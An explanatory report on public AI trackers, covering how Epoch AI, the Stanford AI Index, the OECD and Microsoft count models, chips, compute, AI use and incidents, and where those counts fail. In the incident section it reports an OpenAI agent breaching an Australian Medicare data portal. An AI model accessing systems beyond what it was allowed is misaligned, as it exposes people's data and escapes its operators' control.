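# Public trackers of AI diffusion: what they measure and what they miss

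## What an AI tracker counts and how a count can fail

AI trackers are regularly updated public datasets and reports that record some aspect of how artificial intelligence develops or spreads. Some list AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Others estimate how many specialised chips the world has, or what share of a country's people use AI. A nonprofit institute, a university, an intergovernmental organisation and several AI companies run the best-known ones. Policymakers cite them, and some laws use quantities that trackers record. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model.

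The number of organisations that can build or run the strongest AI depends on the threshold used, and counting countries instead gives a different answer again. In mid-2025 the research institute Epoch AI looked for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the threshold in the EU law. It found 33, made by twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. At ten times that threshold, only two of the models for which Epoch AI had a numerical estimate remain: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3. Seven countries produce frontier models, according to Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion*, an account of a Microsoft report.

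All of those answers concern building a model. Running one is easier, because the user can start from a finished copy of its parameters, the numbers set by training. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the parameters of its flagship model online for anyone to deploy (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Models released in this way are called "open-weight". Running them still takes hardware. The preceding version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs serious hardware to deploy at scale, as Martindale notes in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026). At two bytes each, that many parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home graphics card. The number of organisations that can run such a model therefore depends mostly on who owns or rents chips, which a list of models doesn't show.

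### Three meanings of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of AI to more users, organisations, countries and developers. The definition is broad enough to hide three different processes.

"Diffusion" most often refers to use. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines it as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, and Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) reports that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools within three years. Diffusion can also mean that more developers are able to build strong models. Epoch AI (2026) used the word in this sense when it described "an incredible diffusion of capabilities" in 2025, a year in which Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 came close to American ones only months older. A third meaning is that computing capacity spreads more widely. Microsoft keeps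 a separate index for each of the three, and its *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) names the corresponding groups as users, frontier builders and infrastructure builders.

The distinction matters because the three do not move together. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) by only about four months on average on Epoch AI's combined index of test results, which looks like rapid spread. But computing capacity became more concentrated in the two years before that, even as developers such as DeepSeek were catching up. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and about 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), so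 a list of the companies that own capacity would differ from a list of those that use it.

### The main trackers

Epoch AI, founded in 2021, maintains more than a dozen datasets on subjects ranging from individual models to the world's chip supply. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now produces the *AI Index*, a broad statistical report that first appeared in 2017. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Policy Observatory whose data include the AI chips available in each country's public cloud. Microsoft estimates each country's AI use from telemetry, the usage data that software sends automatically to its maker. Anthropic publishes reports on how people use its Claude models.

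| Tracker | Who runs it | What it counts | Updates | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI databases | Nonprofit research institute | Models and their training; chips; data centres; AI companies; survey answers about AI use | Varies by dataset; the models file daily | Papers, company disclosures, financial reports, satellite images, permits, polls |
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | Technical progress, investment, adoption, public opinion | Roughly yearly | Data that the Index team gathers and collates, with outside research partners |
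| AI Policy Observatory, cloud computing data | OECD | Types of AI chip available, by cloud location | Periodic snapshots | Automated queries to cloud providers' public interfaces |
| AI diffusion reports | Microsoft | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Quarterly | Microsoft telemetry, adjusted with outside statistics |

These sources are not fully independent. Epoch AI lists the AI Index among the publications that cite its research, so where the two agree, they may be reporting the same measurement.

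### Three ways to make a number

A full count is a list of everything that fits a definition. The OECD's cloud data come close to this because a program queries each of seven cloud providers for all its locations and all the chip types offered at each. Epoch AI attempted a full count of models above 10²⁵ operations by checking new releases from large developers, the top models on public leaderboards, and the most popular large models on the download site Hugging Face.

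A sample covers part of a group, and the person using it assumes that the rest is similar. Epoch AI's polling on AI use relies on this assumption, as any opinion poll does.

The remaining method is to estimate from a model, meaning here a set of formulas rather than an AI system. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number from Nvidia's reported revenue and chip prices. The estimate can still be good even though nobody counts the chips directly, but its accuracy depends on the revenue figure, the prices and the formula that combines them.

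Most published figures mix the methods, though this is not always obvious. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft starts with a sample of Windows users who let their machines send diagnostic data, then multiplies by estimates of how many people have a computer and how much they use phones instead. Epoch AI's tally of 33 models also mixes methods. For several models, the developer had published too little to calculate the training computation, so Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tested this approach on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Whether a model near the threshold is listed can therefore depend on an estimate.

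### The units

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Working out 2.5 × 4.0 + 1.5 takes two FLOPs (one multiplication and one addition).

Training compute is the total number of such operations that went into training a model. For language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its models database, gives a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

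The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token, the word fragment that language models read. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A small model with 1 billion parameters that goes once through 20 billion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, of training compute. It would need about 83,000 times as much to reach the EU threshold. Trackers and lawmakers care about training compute because, as Epoch AI has argued, it is a useful proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what a model can do, which is hard to observe.

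AI chips differ in speed, so a raw chip count is not very informative. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a common unit based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Each chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times that of the H100, so 1,000 TPUv7s equal about 2,300 H100e.

An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at this precision, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of that. At 40%, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days.

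Estimates usually come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Suppose a company spent $3 billion on chips at a price somewhere between $25,000 and $40,000 each. A computer picks a random price from that range, divides $3 billion by it, and repeats this a thousand times. The 90% interval is the range left after removing the 50 lowest and 50 highest answers, about 76,000 to 117,000 chips. The middle answer, about 92,000, is the central estimate. Epoch AI uses simulations of this type, with many more uncertain inputs, to estimate the computing power of AI developers. It acknowledges that setting the ranges for those inputs takes some guesswork. The interval also reflects only the uncertainties that the estimator included. If the company in the example really spent $5 billion, the true number of chips may well lie outside the interval.

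### Five ways a count fails

A count fails most obviously when its coverage, the share of the real total that the dataset contains, is low. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, that database held about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. The figure on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page had been 44% in September. Changes in coverage make trends harder to interpret, because a recorded total can rise when real capacity grows or when researchers find more of what already exists. A count with low coverage can still be useful if the missing half resembles the recorded half, since doubling the count then gives a reasonable estimate of the total.

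Selection is biased when the cases a tracker counts differ systematically from those it misses, as they often do. A survey taken at a gym, for example, would overstate how much the whole town exercises. Large data centres make news and small ones may not, and most of those in Epoch AI's database are in the United States. Doubling its American and foreign totals alike to make up for missing centres would therefore misrepresent how they are distributed around the world. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the bias. Microsoft has far more telemetry than any pollster could collect, but it comes mainly from Windows users who have agreed to share it, and Misra and colleagues warn that it is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

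A definition can also exclude what a reader cares about. Microsoft's figure stops at age 64, so it leaves out a 70-year-old who talks to a chatbot every day. Epoch AI's list of 33 omits the many variants that others have built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Both choices are reasonable, and both organisations state them openly. The mistake usually happens later, when someone quotes the number without its definition.

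A count can also be out of date. The list of 33 dates from mid-2025, more than a year ago, and omits everything released since, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The OECD cautions that its snapshots may be late to show changes in the cloud market. AI changes so fast that a lag of a few months can matter more than a moderate measurement error.

The last way a count can fail is by being a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. The OECD's data show which chips a cloud provider offers at a location but not how many, because providers do not publish that through their interfaces. A site with a handful of top-tier chips therefore gets the same grade as one with tens of thousands. H100e is a better proxy, but it relies on the performance that manufacturers specify and ignores whether the chips are in use. Epoch AI's sales figures, for example, include chips that have not yet been installed.

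### Error ranges and blind spots

When a tracker measures something badly, its makers can report a wide error range. A tracker can also have a blind spot, which is something its makers don't know is there because their method cannot detect it, however carefully they apply it. They may have no way to estimate how large the blind spot is.

Epoch AI's search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP involved both. Besides the 33, Epoch named 22 models that it believed were under the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Readers can see this uncertainty and allow for it. But the search started from releases, leaderboards and downloads, so it could not have found models that developers never announced. Better estimates of training compute would settle some of the 22 cases but would not reveal any unannounced models.

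A second dataset can sometimes show how much the first one misses. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres are so obscure that no news story, rumour or existing database mentions them. However, it has a separate estimate of all the chips sold, which should include the chips in those data centres. Comparing the database with this estimate gives the coverage figure of 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The capacity missing from the database could therefore be as little as a quarter of the capacity in it or more than twice as much. The comparison depends on the chip total, which concentrates on the largest chip designers, so computing capacity from smaller ones could be missing from both sides.

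There is no total for unannounced models comparable to the one for chips, because no sales record shows how many models a company has trained and kept private. An interval around such a number would reflect little more than the estimator's guess. Epoch AI instead specifies that it counted "publicly disclosed" models, and its figure of 33 is accurate only with that qualifier.

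## The Stanford AI Index and the OECD AI Policy Observatory

Stanford's AI Index and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory mainly gather other people's data and make them comparable, so a reader who wants to know how far to trust a figure has to find out who produced it. They also do some measuring of their own. The OECD, for example, uses publicly available data to count the sites where cloud companies offer AI chips.

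### The AI Index

The AI Index began as part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and has been published since 2017. Stanford HAI released the ninth edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, in April 2026. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion.

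Epoch AI supplies most of the numbers on models and computing hardware. GitHub provides data on open-source software, and McKinsey and the Index team survey businesses together. Lightcast, LinkedIn, Quid and Zeki also contribute. The team takes other figures from sources such as Cloudscene, which counts data centres, and the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm.

Stanford HAI presents the Index as independent in a field where organisations with a stake in AI produce much of the data, but that independence is limited. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International chair the steering committee, but its members include Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn, which both supply data to the Index. These ties don't show that anyone distorted the figures, but they are a good reason to check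 the source listed under each chart.

The Stanford AI Index acknowledges some gaps in its data. It describes Epoch AI's list of notable models as hand-picked, not a complete count. It also notes that private investment figures probably understate China's spending, because government funds pay for part of it, and that the McKinsey survey on responsible AI has no Chinese respondents.

The largest acknowledged gap in the AI Index is in its chapter on responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed to track progress do not exist for fairness, privacy and explainability (whether a system can give an understandable reason for its output). This is partly because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis, and partly because developers publish few results. The chapter compares seven prominent models on nine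 tests of safety and responsibility, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has published results on more than two of them. Nearly all the developers publish scores on capability tests. They may well run responsibility tests internally, but the Index cannot include unpublished results.

### The OECD AI Policy Observatory

The OECD launched its observatory in 2020. The part governments use most directly is its database of public AI policies, now called the Policy Navigator. According to the OECD, it covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. In early 2023 the older version held about 800, from 69 contributors. Some of that growth must come from wider coverage, so it doesn't measure how fast governments make AI policy.

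Governments supply many of the entries through national contact points, officials whom each country can appoint to submit and correct its entries. OECD experts add others. In its guidance for the older database, the OECD asked contact points to label every initiative with at least one of 25 policy instruments, and warned that unlabelled initiatives were less likely to turn up in searches. A country's visible record therefore depends partly on how diligent one or two officials are.

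Each entry shows the date it was added, so users can check how current the database is. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gives 23 January 2025 as the date President Trump signed the order. The OECD's entry for it, *Executive Order 14179* (2026), was added more than 16 months later, on 3 June 2026, and gives the signing date as 20 January. An OECD analyst updated the entry the next day but did not correct the date. One entry can't establish the typical delay, but it shows that even a well-known policy can be added late.

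Counting entries by country also gives equal weight to initiatives of very different sizes. The OECD's list for the United States includes Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, which counts as one initiative, as does a federal memorandum on buying AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the database more safely, taking the Navigator as a starting inventory and then going through official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in each jurisdiction.

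The OECD had also long planned its own index to score how well countries carry out its 2019 recommendation on AI, and it published the technical paper on 19 February 2026 (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 indicators across five policy areas, including research investment, workforce training and international cooperation. The OECD estimates missing values from other data (imputation), so a country's score can rest partly on estimates. The index covers only OECD members, and its results are for 2023 and 2024, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary on the site of Ukraine's repository of academic texts. The index was originally meant to inform a review of the OECD's AI principles due in 2024, with help from an expert group that included Stanford HAI, but it came out more than a year late.

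### What compilers do well

Organisations that compile data are often most useful because they keep collecting it for many years. The AI Index's series on notable models runs from 2003 to 2025, long enough to show the decline of universities as developers. In 2025, industry produced 93 of the 102 models and academia produced two. Few organisations would keep collecting the data just to show this change.

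Because the Index covers many topics, readers can also see contrasts they would miss if they read only about models. The United States leads the Index's tables on notable models and private investment but ranks 24th in the share of people using generative AI. Stanford HAI releases the data behind the Index's charts, so readers can check them.

Compilers can also persuade others to adopt their definitions. In 2024 an OECD expert group defined an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to certain kinds of harm. McKinsey's survey for the AI Index uses that definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses it to judge whether a country's law requires anyone to report serious incidents. Comparing a survey of companies with a reading of statutes would have little point without a shared definition.

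### How a gap travels

One of the main takeaways in the 2026 AI Index is headed with the claim that the United States has the most "AI data centers", and the text beneath gives the number as 5,427. The chart in the chapter, based on Cloudscene data, counts data centres without mentioning AI, and many data centres only host websites and company records. The summary added the word "AI", so anyone who quotes the takeaway repeats the mistake.

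Stanford made that error itself, but another weakness came from Cloudscene's data, which counts every facility as one, whatever its size. China, with 449 facilities, therefore ranks below Germany and the United Kingdom, which is not a believable ranking of capacity to run AI. The chapter warns that the count ignores size, computing capacity and use, but the takeaway omits this warning.

The Index probably understates the world's AI computing capacity, which it puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. The figure rests on Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates of chip sales. Stanford HAI's quarterly chart of those estimates shows 3.9 million H100e arriving in the third quarter of 2025 and only 0.5 million in the fourth. Fourth-quarter estimates for some companies were most likely still missing, since deliveries almost certainly did not fall by 86% in three months. If the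 fourth quarter had matched the third, the total would be about 20.4 million, a fifth higher.

The same gap affects a second headline figure, the power capacity of AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates this by multiplying the rated power of the chips by roughly 2.5, to allow for cooling and other equipment. The estimate has the same suspicious dip in the final quarter, and the total comes to 29.6 gigawatts, which the Index compares with New York state's peak demand of about 31. If the fourth quarter had equalled the third, the total would have been about 32.5, above New York's peak. A footnote warns that the chip estimates show broad trends and that coverage varies by manufacturer, but it does not mention an incomplete quarter.

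The Index and Epoch AI share these data, so a reader who suspects a gap has to look at the shape of the curve or check the chip companies' accounts.

### How much delay costs

The AI Index edition published in April 2026 gives total computing capacity at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI reports that this capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which is about 1.5-fold in four months and 3-fold in eleven. If growth has held at that rate, the published total was about two-thirds of actual capacity when the report came out, and by early December 2026 it is only about a third.

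In April the Index reported that the parameter counts developers disclose had stayed near 1 trillion for three years. That was a fair description of the data when the editors wrote it, but by November there was a model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Other chapters go out of date more slowly. The Index's count of the 100 most-cited AI papers stops at 2024, but papers need time to gather citations, and a year's delay seldom reverses a trend like China's rise from 33 of those papers in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The Index's model count for a given year can also differ between editions, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. For trends, it is safer to take all the years from the latest edition, because combining numbers from several editions can show growth that never happened.

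### Counting incidents

AI incidents are harder to count than anything discussed so far because they leave no sales or registration records, and often nobody admits to them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds cases automatically. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor works. The company Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD's software selects about 1,000 events a day that have AI-related tags. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify every article separately, and the event takes the most common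 label among its articles. Another model compares the event's summary with the ten most similar ones on file and decides whether they belong together. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

The OECD's June 2025 entry *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* shows how the labelling works. It describes engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. The software labelled four of the entry's eight articles as describing a hazard, two as describing an incident and two as neither, so the event counts as a hazard. Three more articles like the two labelled "incident" would have made it an incident, even if the engineers had done nothing different.

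The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to become a separate event. A scandal that keeps leading to inquiries and court cases may therefore be counted more than once. The method also changed in November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling older cases, so a trend line across that date may mix two methods. The daily number of incidents or hazards is also unclear, since the same OECD page puts it at around 10 in one place and 30 on average in another.

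Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which dates from 2020. Human editors check that AI was sufficiently involved and merge multiple reports of the same event into a single incident. Stanford HAI uses the database as its primary source because the records are reliable and stable. However, relying on people slows additions and tilts coverage towards English-language media and prominent cases. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

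The OECD monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That pace would give about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the other database's total for 2025. A gap that large suggests that the level of either count reflects the counting method more than the actual number of incidents. The trends may still be informative, and both counts are rising steeply.

### What a rise can mean

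A count of incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in a year. That alone doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous, because incident databases don't measure how much AI is used or what share of incidents they catch. If AI use doubled over that year and the database caught the same share of incidents as before, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only a quarter, incidents per use rose by about 24%. And if neither use nor incidents per use changed, a 55% increase in the share of incidents caught would produce the same total.

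Some evidence suggests that reporting accounts for part of the rise. TIME attributes it partly to increased media attention. The OECD notes that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", while the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* describes the share as stable. Either way, coverage of AI in general has grown at least as fast as coverage of its harms. This weakens the case that AI is becoming more dangerous per use, but it isn't conclusive, because news is a poor proxy for use. A year with many product launches would lower the share even if every product were becoming more dangerous.

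McKinsey's survey has a known denominator, the organisations that answered. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of them reported an incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Provided that managers notice incidents and report them, incidents seem to have become more frequent within a small group of organisations without spreading to more of them.

The Australian case from 2026 shows how that last condition can fail. In June an OpenAI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser) breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Unless journalists knew before ministers did, a news-based count for June, July or August could not have included it.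 The OECD's procedure, which works through the news of the past few days, would presumably have added it to the autumn's figures once the story broke. Detection should have been unusually easy here, because the system belonged to a national government in an English-speaking country. A similar breach at a small company might never reach the press.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more careful record of incidents involving only agents. They searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases, and merged duplicates to reduce 602 candidates to 487 records. Each record has a supporting quotation, and the registry separates cases in which someone suffered a real consequence from those in which a researcher only showed that it could happen.

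The overall share of records involving real harm, 38%, is mostly a result of how many records of each type the registry contains. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records that came from actual attacks or from agents failing without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 that came from researchers' demonstrations or from people reporting flaws. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations and flaws with the same rate of harm, the overall share would have dropped to about 24% without any change in how the agents behaved.

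Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involve real harm. Excluding the 75 records from one independent researcher's website raises that share to 31%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their counts depend on who publishes, and they decline to estimate failure rates or rank companies. They have no figure for how many agents are running or how many tasks those agents complete, so they have no denominator for their count of 487. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation comes with a similar caution that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur, although aviation authorities can at least count flights.

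The registry's makers declare a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells security products for agents. An alarming failure rate would have suited their employer, so their refusal to calculate a rate is more credible. They also point out that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in such a catalogue, so ranking vendors by number of records would penalise those that report their own failures.

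## Released models and their training compute

Most of the AI Index's numbers on models come from Epoch AI's database, which held 3,545 AI models on 13 June 2026. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the database's documentation, requires each model to have a component that learns, to have actually been trained, and to have reliable documentation showing that it exists and is relevant to machine learning.

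A model can qualify without a paper. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, has no paper of its own but qualifies because other sources confirm that it existed. A purely theoretical work on similar systems doesn't qualify, because its author trained no model.

### Which models count as notable

Epoch AI marks some of its entries as notable, and these are the ones the AI Index counts. A model needs to pass only one of these tests:

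- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally shown by the best result on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- historical importance
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model is just as notable for some other reason

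The cost test gets harder over time, so a model that would have qualified a few years ago might not qualify today. Once the most expensive model has cost $500 million, a new one must cost $5 million to pass. The definitions also differ between pages, and Epoch AI's overview of the database still lists the citation threshold as 1,000.

A fine-tune (a model made by training an existing one further) can pass Epoch AI's user test. For example, if a small company adapted an open-weight model to answer legal questions and two million people a month used the result, it would pass. Epoch AI usually prefers the version of a model that took the most compute, but it also includes other versions that are notable in their own right. The number of users can be hard to prove because downloads don't show how many people use a model. If the company publishes no user figures, the fine-tune's inclusion may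 depend on the staff's discretion.

A developer might announce a strong model in a blog post, offer it through a website and disclose nothing else. The post and some independent test results would be enough to show that the model exists, but there would be no paper to cite, and the training cost would be a guess. The model still qualifies as notable if it tops a recognised benchmark. If it comes second on all of them, its inclusion may again depend on the discretion of Epoch AI's staff, who can include a model that offers the best performance at its price. Secrecy is therefore more likely to keep a fairly good model off the notable list than a leading one.

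### Counting operations and counting chip hours

When a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count operations, using the rule of six per parameter per token. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, is one of the best-documented models of recent years. It has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

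Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The formula should count only these active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate training compute 20-fold.

The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

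Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Records* applies this method to Llama 2 70B as well. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip hours on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of about 312 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 40%:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two estimates differ by about 9%. They would be equal at a utilisation of 43.5%, well within the usual range of 30 to 50%. Across that range, the hardware method gives estimates from 5.8 × 10²³ to 9.7 × 10²³, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. The close match is good evidence that both methods work for a conventional model whose developer publishes the inputs.

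### Working backwards from test scores

Developers of many leading models do not publish the information needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, its staff use models with known training compute to fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model they are estimating, and take the median across benchmarks.

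The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. In Epoch's tests on models with known compute, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the method's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ was above it.

Estimates of training compute based on a model's scores are likely to be too high when algorithms improve. A developer with a more efficient training method needs less compute to reach a given score, but a curve fitted to older models gives the amount those models would have needed. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason. The estimates are also imprecise near the top of the curve, where a one-point difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

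Epoch AI also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects test scores. The estimates already assume such a relationship, so the argument would be circular.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The rule of six operations per parameter per token suits pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. Developers of leading models now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model has to generate the text it learns from, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token generated. If the model generates ten tokens for every one that the developer trains it on, the total is about 26 operations per parameter for each training token, more than four times what the rule gives. To estimate this compute, an outsider would need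 to know how many attempts the model made and how many the developer discarded.

The hardware method still works if the published chip hours cover every phase of training, although utilisation may differ between generating text and learning from it. The benchmark method has a more basic problem, because a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 works at length before answering, and its score depends partly on the compute used to answer. Epoch AI therefore included o1 and its successor o3 in its list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP without giving a number. It reasoned that they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and that OpenAI had enough chips.

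### How wide the ranges are

Epoch AI gives most entries a confidence label. Each label has stood for a 90% interval since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The table shows what the labels mean for a model estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Label | Allowed error, up or down | Range around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
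| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI can label an estimate Confident even if it has to guess the utilisation. But small omissions can make the range much wider. MedBERT's developers reported using one chip for a week to train the medical language model, but did not give the numerical precision, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is Epoch AI's example of a Speculative entry, because the information on its hardware and training time is second-hand.

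Even an estimate labeled Confident must exceed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its whole range to be above the EU threshold. Of the 33 models on the list, 25 have numerical estimates, and 13 of those are below that level. Some of the 13 are more exact than the label requires, such as the figure for Inflection-2, which its developer reported directly as 1.0 × 10²⁵. But for several others, correcting one wrong assumption could take the model off the list.

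### What the database covers

Coverage is best for language and vision models developed since 2018, with 1,801 language entries and 536 vision entries. The database has 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, and only 215 models of any type from before 2010. Coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is probably less complete. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but minor ones can take months, so the latest months in any chart are probably incomplete.

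Most models in the database have no compute figure. When it held 3,731 models, Epoch AI had parameter counts for 64% of them and training compute for 38%. Coverage is better for notable models. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 have a compute value. The yearly number with a known value has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly a gap in the data, partly because small models need time to gather citations and partly because leading developers publish less than they used to.

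Of the 33 largest models of mid-2025, 25 had a numerical estimate of training compute, and Epoch AI rated nine of those estimates as high-precision. The eight models without a number all came from OpenAI and Google. Some of the estimates are based on very little evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI started from comments by Anthropic suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

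Public information about the training compute of 2026's leading models is unlikely to be better. They are reasoning models too, so the benchmark method works poorly for them. Outsiders were still asking for the figures in December, when Hannah Ritchie argued in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that AI companies know the training compute of their leading models and could publish it right away.

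### The decline in disclosure

According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without training code and made only four fully open source. (The Index's chart of notable models shows 102 for the year, so the two counts must cover different sets of models.) Missing code makes a model hard to reproduce but doesn't prevent an estimate of its training compute. Parameter counts and dataset sizes matter more for that estimate, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that developers increasingly withhold those too.

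*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough information. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data and compute), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two people independently scored each answer and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

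The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but this drop overstates how much less the same companies disclose. Much of it comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The four companies they scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Across the eight companies for which Wan and colleagues give scores in both years, the average fell from about 53 to 47, and that comparison still mixes old and new indicators.

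Some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs published the training compute of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company.

A lower score doesn't always mean less information for a compute tracker. In 2024 Meta disclosed using 16,000 A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip but not the number, which Wan and colleagues classed as a partial regression. But it also reported 7.38 million chip hours, a figure more useful than the number of chips for the hardware method.

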